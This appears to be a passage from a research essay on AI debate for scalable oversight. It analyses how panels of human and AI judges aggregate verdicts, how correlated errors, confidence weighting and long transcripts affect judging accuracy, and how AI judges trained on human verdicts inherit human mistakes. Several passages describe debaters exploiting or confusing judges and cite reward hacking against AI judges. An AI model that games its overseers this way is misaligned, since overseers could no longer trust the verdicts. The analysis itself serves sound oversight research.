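In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose there are N judges, an odd number, and each independently has the same chance p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

P = sum over k from (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k judges are right. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, at least four have to be right:

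35 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4³ + 21 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4² + 7 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4 + 0.6⁷ ≈ 0.71.

The panel is right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for each member. But if each judge is right 40% of the time, the same calculation gives the panel only 29%. If each is right 50% of the time, voting makes no difference.

A panel's average accuracy can be misleading about a particular vote. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), when the majority leads by d votes, the chance that it is right is

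1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

When the seven judges on the panel are each right 60% of the time, a unanimous verdict is right 94% of the time. A 4–3 verdict is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge alone. Anyone who relies on a panel's verdict should therefore know how the votes split.

Panels are most useful when a single decision matters, such as whether to approve a piece of work, and less clearly useful for training. If judges' errors are random, they average out over many debates even with one judge per debate, and a developer who can collect seven verdicts might learn as much from one verdict on each of seven questions as from seven on the same question.

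### When judges share a mistake

The calculation for seven judges assumes that they err independently. Suppose instead that two-thirds of the questions are straightforward and each judge gets 80% of them right. The other third are commonly misread, and each judge gets only 20% of them right. Average accuracy is still 60%. A panel of seven gets 97% of the straightforward questions right but only 3% of the others, or about 66% overall. That is about the same as three judges with independent errors, who would get 65%. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's accuracy above two-thirds.

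Judges of a debate can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They all read what the same two debaters chose to write, so if the honest debater leaves out the decisive passage, none of them sees it. They may also share an intuition about how stories usually go, or forget the same qualifier because it isn't part of the gist. *Accord* (2026), a proposal for settling disputes on a blockchain with panels of jurors, lists similar causes: shared sources, common misinformation, evidence shaped by one party, and the biases of a profession.

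Correlation measures how often judges are wrong together. If each of K judges is wrong a share ε of the time, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the share of wrong votes is

(1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, uses this expression to explain why voting helped so little. Its best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model.

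With independent judges, ρ is zero and the term in square brackets is 1. Dividing K by that term therefore gives the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance:

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, seven judges are worth 1.75 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than two. If the correlation falls to 0.1, seven judges are worth more than four. Finding judges who make different mistakes can therefore help more than adding judges. The title of another study of AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), suggests that nine judges can be worth only two, which by this formula would require a correlation of about 0.44.

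Diversity helps only if the added judges are right more often than not. A judge who is right 40% of the time would lower the accuracy of a simple vote, even if their mistakes were unusual.

### Weighting votes by reliability

When some judges are better than others, their votes should count for more. The right weights follow from Bayes' rule. If a judge is right with probability p, their vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer they chose by p/(1 − p). For judges who err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

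log odds for A = sum over judges of sᵢ × log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)),

where sᵢ is 1 if judge i voted for A and −1 if the judge voted for B. The panel chooses A if the total is positive. This assumes that A and B were equally likely beforehand.

A judge who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, and a judge who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1. If five 60% judges agree with each other and disagree with the 90% judge, their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, so the 90% judge should outvote them. A sixth 60% judge on their side would raise their odds to about 11.4 to 1, and they should then win. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

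The formula requires an estimate of each judge's reliability. Developers could base it on the judge's record on questions with known answers, or on the confidence the judge states with each verdict. UK AISI lists both approaches as open questions, asking whether training improves when developers give less weight to a rater's less confident choices, or to raters who are less well calibrated.

Weighting votes by stated confidence works only if that confidence is calibrated, and the formula is most sensitive to errors at the top of the scale. Judges in Michael and colleagues' debates were right only 88% of the time when they reported at least 95% confidence. Suppose one such judge votes for A with 95% confidence, and two well-calibrated judges vote for B with 75% each. The formula gives odds of 19 to 1 for A against 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 for B, so the panel chooses A. But the first judge's true odds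 of being right are only about 7 to 1, so the panel should have chosen B.

A developer could correct for this by replacing each stated confidence with how often past verdicts at that confidence were right. That again requires questions with known answers, and a correction learned from short stories may not apply to computer code. Khan and colleagues capped confidence at 95%, which at least limits how much one very sure judge can outweigh the others.

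### Pooling verdicts on the story questions

Khan and colleagues had between four and eight human verdicts on each question under each protocol, so they could calculate how panels of different sizes would have done. They tried four rules: following the most confident judge, taking a simple majority, adding up the confidence behind each answer, and adding up the squares of those confidences. All four improved accuracy. The two that added up confidence did best, raising accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Pooling verdicts helped in consultancy too, but debate remained more accurate.

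That is close to what independent judges would achieve. By Condorcet's formula, a panel of three independent judges who are each right 88% of the time would be right 96% of the time, and a panel of five would be right 99% of the time. But the comparison is rough because there were only 47 questions, each worth about two percentage points.

Khan and colleagues also couldn't tell whether pooling mainly made up for careless judges or for weak debaters. In the interactive debates, each judge took part in a separate exchange, so one judge may have seen a passage that the honest debater never quoted to another. The most common error was a poor choice of quotations, so a panel whose members all read the same transcript might gain less from pooling.

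Their AI judges gained less from voting. Asking GPT-4-Turbo for three verdicts on a debate and taking the majority raised accuracy by four percentage points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a percentage point. The judges were right in only 54% of consultancies, so they were probably wrong more often than right when the consultant was lying, and in those cases a majority vote is wrong even more often than a single verdict.

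### Discarding uncertain verdicts

Researchers can also use confidence to choose which verdicts to keep. Khan and colleagues had judges read finished debate transcripts, then discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of them.

Since overall accuracy was 88%, the accuracy on the rejected 35% must have been about

(0.88 − 0.65 × 0.94) / 0.35 ≈ 77%.

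Out of 100 verdicts, the cutoff therefore keeps 61 right ones and 4 wrong ones, and rejects 27 right ones and 8 wrong ones. It removes two-thirds of the errors, but more than three-quarters of the verdicts it rejects are right.

If a developer leaves the rejected questions out of training, the model gets no feedback on the questions that judges found hardest, and its answers to them will depend on what it has learned from easier ones. Debaters may also learn to exploit the cutoff. If a rejected debate carries no penalty for either side, a debater who expects to lose gains by confusing the judge.

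The cutoff may be more useful for sending uncertain questions to more people. Suppose two extra judges read each of the 35 rejected debates, each of the three judges is right 77% of the time on these, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three would be right about 87% of the time, which would raise overall accuracy from 88% to 91%. This would take 170 verdicts per 100 questions, compared with 300 if three people judged everything.

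The same cutoff can give much less accurate results on other questions. In Carro and colleagues' debates on unfamiliar science, keeping only the human verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, far short of 94%. Raising the cutoff to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and left just 28% of the verdicts. Their confidence scale ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" and wasn't strictly a probability, which may explain part of the difference. A developer can't choose a suitable cutoff without knowing the right answers to some similar questions.

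### Panels of people

Carro and colleagues also studied how groups judge those debates. To study voting, they sorted 216 people who had already judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, without bringing them together. The members of each group had read the same debate. To study discussion, they had 127 people judge a debate alone and then join an online chat of two to four judges for 3 to 10 minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Another 105 people each joined a discussion with two AI judges, one assigned to each answer, without being told that the other judges were AIs.

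The table shows how often the groups were right under voting, and how often individual people were right under discussion.

| Human judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Vote weighted by confidence, same groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
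| Discussion with two AI judges | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is statistically significant, but it compares the same groups before and after reading a debate, so it mostly measures the effect of the debate. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 47 of the 72 groups and the plain majority vote for 45, so weighting itself added less than three percentage points.

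Grouping people also helped only modestly. The judges of these debates, including some who were not in the voting groups, were right 58.6% of the time on their own. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, almost exactly what the groups achieved. But with 72 groups, the margin of error on the groups' result is about 11 points either way.

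The groups' accuracy depended far more on what their members believed than on the voting rule. In half of the groups, most members held the true general belief about the topic, such as that reliable supersonic aircraft exist. With majority voting, those groups were right 83% of the time after the debate. Groups in which most members held the false belief were right only 42% of the time, or 44% when votes were weighted by confidence, even though the debate had helped both kinds of group.

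Discussion made people more confident without making them more accurate. In the human groups, six people switched to the right answer and seven switched to the wrong one, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale. In the discussions with AI judges, nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These people's confidence would have been a less informative basis for weighting or discarding verdicts after the discussion than before it.

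### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues used only AI judges to test larger panels, different mixes of judges and the behaviour of judges in the minority. They instructed each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief, and split each panel 2 to 1 or 4 to 3 between the two beliefs. In most panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. In the mixed panels, the judges came from five models and each had a different demographic description.

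| AI judges | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 3 judges | 50.5% | 53.8% | No discussion |
| Majority vote, 7 judges | 52.5% | 56.3% | No discussion |
| Weighted vote, 3 judges | 52.5% | 55.3% | No discussion |
| Weighted vote, 7 judges | 63.1% | 62.1% | No discussion |
| Discussion, one model, 3 judges | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, one model, 7 judges | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
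| Discussion, mixed models, 3 judges | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Discussion, mixed models, 7 judges | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |
| Compulsory consensus, one model, 3 judges | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Many of these figures are close to 50% because half the panels had a majority that started with the false belief. After the debate, a majority vote of three was right 95% of the time when most judges had started with the true belief, and 12% of the time when most had started with the false one. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three under any rule.

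In panels of seven AI judges, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 21% to 43% when most of the judges had been given a false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 81% when most had been given a true one. The judges' confidence depended more on whether an answer fitted the belief they had been given than on whether it was correct. Judges with the false belief were less confident when they were right, so the weighted vote gave their correct answers less weight.

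Requiring a consensus gave the lowest accuracy, but part of the drop may be due to how the panels were scored. Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it never agreed, which happened in 4% of panels, and accuracy fell by only five points during the discussion.

When the panels discussed a debate, judges in the minority changed their answers more often than those in the majority. In panels of three copies of one model, 25% of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave in.

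In panels of one model, judges in the minority seemed to give in mainly when they were right. The table gives the share of minority judges who changed their answer.

| AI panel | Correct minority gave up the right answer | Incorrect minority adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One model, 3 judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| One model, 7 judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Mixed models, 3 judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
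| Mixed models, 7 judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the panels of three copies, the correct minority gave in more often than the incorrect one despite being more confident, though the difference was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may have been more persuasive, or that the judges may have held more firmly to the false belief they had been given. The reversal in mixed panels was significant with seven judges but not with three.

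Mixed panels of seven were also the only ones whose accuracy rose significantly during discussion. This supports the case for diversity, but the mixed panels varied both the models and their demographic descriptions, so it is unclear which helped. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in mixed panels and have no comparable figures for human minorities.

### Discussion and memory

Research on other tasks gives more reason to expect discussion to help. Bahrami and colleagues found in 2010 that two people who discussed a faint visual signal could judge it more accurately than the better of them could alone, provided they were about equally good at seeing it. In a 2018 study by Navajas and colleagues, also cited by Carro and colleagues, one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined answers more accurate than independent individual answers.

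Differences between the tasks may explain the different results. Each member of Bahrami's pairs had their own view of the signal, so each had something to tell the other. Navajas and colleagues asked for numerical estimates, so groups could discard absurd figures, and errors in opposite directions could cancel. Carro and colleagues' judges chose between two answers after all reading the same 600 words, so they had little new information to share unless someone had missed or forgotten something.

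Long transcripts leave more to forget, so a panel might gain more from discussing them. If each judge independently has a 14% chance of recalling a given idea unit, the chance that at least one judge recalls it is

1 − 0.86³ ≈ 36%

for three judges, and 65% for seven. In practice, people tend to remember the same central points and forget the same details, so the real gain would be smaller.

Psychologists have also found that a group recalling together usually remembers more than one person would, but less than the same number of people would if they recalled separately and then combined their lists. One explanation is that hearing someone else's recollections disrupts the way a person would retrieve the material on their own. Topics that the group doesn't mention can also become harder to remember, as they did in discussions of the September 11 attacks. Judges could avoid some of these losses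 by writing down the decisive points before they talk.

If one judge remembers a qualifier, that helps the panel only if the others believe it. Jurors who disagree about what a witness said may follow the most confident among them. Discussion could help debate judges who have a transcript by revealing disagreements about what a debater wrote, which they can then check. Carro and colleagues didn't test memory before and after the discussions, and their debates were too short to show much of this effect. A better test would use long transcripts and count each judge's false memories before and after discussion.

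### The case for juries

According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries make judge hacking harder. A debater who has learned one judge's weaknesses would need an argument that also works on most of the other judges.

In the earlier example of a recursive debate, with 100 possible final claims and a judge who errs 1% of the time, a dishonest debater had a 63% chance of having a claim that would fool the judge. With a panel of three such judges whose errors are also independent of each other, the chance that a given claim fools at least two of them is about 0.03%, and the chance that any of the 100 does so is about 3%.

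The benefit depends almost entirely on the judges having different weaknesses. If all three judges share half of their errors, the debater's chance of finding a winning claim rises from 3% to about 40%, and adding judges with the same weaknesses would barely reduce it. Voudouris and colleagues predict that majority voting will preserve a shared bias and that larger panels won't help. This happened in the AI panels where most judges had the same false belief.

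The judges also have to be right more often than not on the claims a debater would choose, not just on average. Carro and colleagues didn't test this with their panels. The speeches that Liu and colleagues selected with AI judges also worked on people, which is some evidence that judges share weaknesses. Researchers could measure the overlap among people by optimising arguments against some human judges and then showing the same arguments to other human judges. If the arguments worked about equally well on both groups, a panel would offer little protection.

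## Whether AI judges can stand in for people

A panel of three people needs three times as many verdicts as a single judge, and researchers can rarely collect even one human verdict per debate. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements from people, which took more than a thousand hours, or over nine minutes each on average. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI judges. Many experiments on debate use only AI judges.

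Training needs far more verdicts than an experiment does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the AI judge gives eight verdicts on every attempt, and their average becomes the reward. At that rate, a training run of 1,000 steps with 500 attempts each would need 4 million verdicts. At nine minutes per verdict, this would take people 600,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 300 people. Even one verdict per attempt would take 75,000 hours.

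In an experiment about human oversight, an AI judge should make the same mistakes people would, because the experiment is meant to predict how well people would do. An AI judge that supplies the reward in training only needs to be right. A model that is more accurate than people could therefore be a good judge for training but a poor substitute for people in an experiment.

### Comparisons from 2024

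Khan and colleagues tested people and AI judges on the same kind of questions about stories. The table gives the share of correct answers, with GPT-4-Turbo as the AI judge.

| What the judge had | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and the AI judge, though the sets of questions were not identical. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people and only 6 for the AI judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore 10 points with people and 22 with the AI judge, so an experiment with AI judges alone would have overstated the advantage for people.

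With the whole story, the AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo, answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, about as well as people who can read the text. Weak reading therefore doesn't explain why it did worse at judging debates. It had more trouble working out the answer from what two debaters chose to quote.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges as stand-ins for people on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and four models served as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions without a hidden article, Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (judging copies of itself) did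 better alone, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one side chose its own answer, the judges rejected more of the wrong answers but also more of the right ones.

The 2024 study had no human judges, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. They also suspected that the AI judges were poorly prepared to judge an argument between two other models, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or made them worse.

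Researchers have since trained debaters on AI judges' verdicts, which has exposed weaknesses that a test without training could not. In 2024, cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference, but that finding now looks less general because an additional turn made up for a weaker judge in the 2026 training experiment.

### Newer judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues gave their debates on unfamiliar science to much newer AI judges. Debate had made people more accurate, but most of the AI judges showed no comparable gain. In one condition, the AI judges answered before and after the debate. In another, they judged with an assigned general belief about the topic, and that belief was true half the time.

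| AI judge | No assigned belief: before → after | Assigned belief: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044), with a net gain of 11 correct verdicts out of 198. Claude Sonnet 4 had a net loss of 12 out of 190, which was not significant (p = 0.068). Both changes are too small to be strong evidence about either model. Three small open models also got worse, but only Gemma 3 4B did so significantly, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

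These judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so the comparison with people is uneven. By the inequality used for longer debates, a judge who starts at 85% accuracy improves only if the debate corrects wrong answers at more than 5.7 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. People in this study started at 41.3%, so a ratio above 0.7 was enough for them. Khan and colleagues' AI judges had much more to gain because the questions were about a hidden story, and they couldn't have known the answers.

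Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate. Among the judges, Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, while the small models may be too weak to follow it. But the researchers didn't vary the gap deliberately, and people differ from language models in more than ability.

### Whether AI judges make human mistakes

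In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and had it judge the same claims after the same debates. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. These averages can't show whether GPT-4o and people got the same claims wrong.

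GPT-4o without a persona matched the human average almost exactly, yet it gave the same verdict as the person in only 67.9% of debates. With a persona, the figure was 66.1%. Some of this agreement comes from both being right. If people are right a share h of the time, the model a share m, and they agree a share A of the time, then the share of debates that both get wrong is

(1 + A − h − m) / 2.

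Without a persona, the model and people were both wrong in 14% of debates, calculated as (1 + 0.679 − 0.701 − 0.698)/2. People were wrong in 29.9% of debates, so the model repeated about 47% of their mistakes, compared with the 30% expected if its errors were independent of theirs. With a persona, it repeated about 29%, compared with 22% expected by chance. These estimates assume that the accuracy and agreement figures come from the same sessions.

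The personas were meant to make GPT-4o judge like particular people, but in debate they made it more accurate and less likely to share people's errors. In consultancy, they raised its agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. Even a perfect stand-in would not reach 100%, because people also disagree with each other about the same debate, so the right comparison would be with how often two people give the same verdict.

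Assigning beliefs to models in Carro and colleagues' study also failed to reproduce human behaviour. Debate more than doubled the accuracy of people with a false general belief. Among models assigned a false belief, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model may therefore have kept its answer because it was following the first half of that instruction, not because the debate failed to convince it.

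AI judges may agree with people more when they compare arguments than when they score them. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested AI judges on more than 600 debate speeches that many people had already rated. The strongest models often ranked the speeches as people did but gave them consistently lower scores. If an AI judge scored both debaters lower by the same amount, the verdict between them would not change, but a developer who accepted every argument above a fixed score could accept fewer than if people had done the scoring.

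### AI judges on long transcripts

By the end of a long debate, a person has forgotten most of the wording at the start, while an AI judge still has every word available if the transcript fits within its input limit. But several recent studies show that the AI judge may use that text badly. These studies measure length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and 1,000 tokens is roughly 750 English words.

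Some AI judges handle long texts well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on LongRewardBench, which pairs a long text with two candidate responses. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. A small decision model, Kev-4B, fell from 78% at 4,000 tokens to 44% at 64,000, although only nine questions were that long. The benchmark, which *LongRM* (2025) introduced, takes its texts from existing collections of long documents. The responses can be short, so the judge mainly has to find the relevant passage in the text. In a debate, the arguments themselves may be long, and they conflict.

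*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on long texts, such as research reports and surveys averaging about 9,250 tokens, and compared each verdict with an expert's. Average accuracy was 56% across all the models and instructions tested, and the best combination of model and instructions reached 67%. Many of the verdicts were about quality, which is more subjective than whether an answer is true. Accuracy fell with length on some tasks but not on others, and some judges did better with longer texts on creative writing.

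In one case, an AI judge overrated a long response, much as a person might be impressed by a thorough speech. A user had asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly on general topics, with only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. The AI judge gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

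Chen and colleagues also tested each pair of texts in both orders. GPT-5.2 picked the text in the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 46% of the creative-writing pairs and 56% of the medical reviews. Choosing at random would produce a reversal half the time. Kimi K2.6, another language model, reversed its verdict in only 11% and 23%. Khan and colleagues countered this bias by having the AI judge read every debate in both orders. They also limited the number of words, because AI judges favoured longer arguments too.

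Transcripts of AI agents at work are closer to what overseers may have to read. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, had AI judges choose the better of two such transcripts. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The decline was steepest for judges that read both transcripts together. However, individual transcripts averaged only 1,200 to 6,600 tokens, which means few pairs can have been longer than 32,000. The answers counted as correct also came mostly from other AI judges, with people checking a sample.

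When a user changed a request partway through, weak AI judges often preferred the agent that had carried out the original plan. Judges also overlooked a safety violation at the end of a transcript if the agent had behaved helpfully until then. A person could make either mistake, but a reminder might fix it. The AI judges already had the changed request and the violation in the text they received, so they had not forgotten them in the human sense.

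People have an advantage when a debate is about the wrong question, because a person who notices that both sides have misunderstood what "crew" means can say so or reject both answers. Developers can instruct an AI judge to look for such problems, but the judges in these experiments mostly had to pick one of two options or give a score. AI judges are easier to test for order effects, because a developer can run one again with the speeches swapped, whereas a person who rereads a debate remembers the first reading.

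Since different models fail on different texts, a developer might choose the judge to suit the transcript. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a system that predicts which AI judges will be reliable on a given text and picks a jury from them. Judges, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash, became less accurate as responses got longer. However, the system needs examples with trusted verdicts to make its predictions, and few exist for long debates.

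### How a judge trained on human verdicts inherits human error

Developers could try to make an AI judge more like people by training it on their verdicts, as the original debate proposal suggested. Suppose that a share q of people choose answer A after reading a debate, and the model predicts that share as p. A common training method penalises the model by

−q × log₂(p) − (1 − q) × log₂(1 − p),

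which is smallest when p = q. The model does best by predicting what people will say, whether or not they are right.

Suppose A is correct but a misleading argument persuades 70% of people to choose B. A model that predicts 30% for A has a penalty of about 0.88 bits. A model that detects the misleading argument and gives A 90% has a penalty of about 2.37 bits. Training therefore pushes the second model towards the human mistake.

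A model trained on human verdicts can avoid people's random errors. If 80% of people choose the right answer and the rest err through carelessness, a model that learns this and picks the more likely verdict will be right every time. Suppose instead that people are right 80% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 30% of the time on the other tenth, where a false answer appeals to intuition. The average person is then right 75% of the time. A model that has learned people's verdicts perfectly and always picks the more likely one is right on the first 90% of questions and wrong on all the others. It is more accurate than the people who trained it, but all its errors are systematic.

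Checking the model against new human verdicts would not reveal the problem. The model would agree with people 79% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7). A judge that was always right would agree with them only 75% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3), so a developer who chose the judge that agreed with people most often would choose the biased model.

No published experiment appears to have trained an AI judge on human verdicts about debates and then measured which errors it acquired. The closest evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which notes that systems learn to exploit both AI judges and reward models trained on human ratings. A judge trained on human verdicts could also make errors of its own, because it has to predict how people would respond to arguments unlike any they have judged.

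Researchers could use story questions with known answers to measure both the errors an AI judge inherits from people and the errors it introduces itself. They would train the judge on some people's verdicts, test it on new debates that other people had also judged, and look separately at the questions most people got wrong. The judge's errors on those questions would probably be inherited, while its errors on questions that people usually get right would come from the model.
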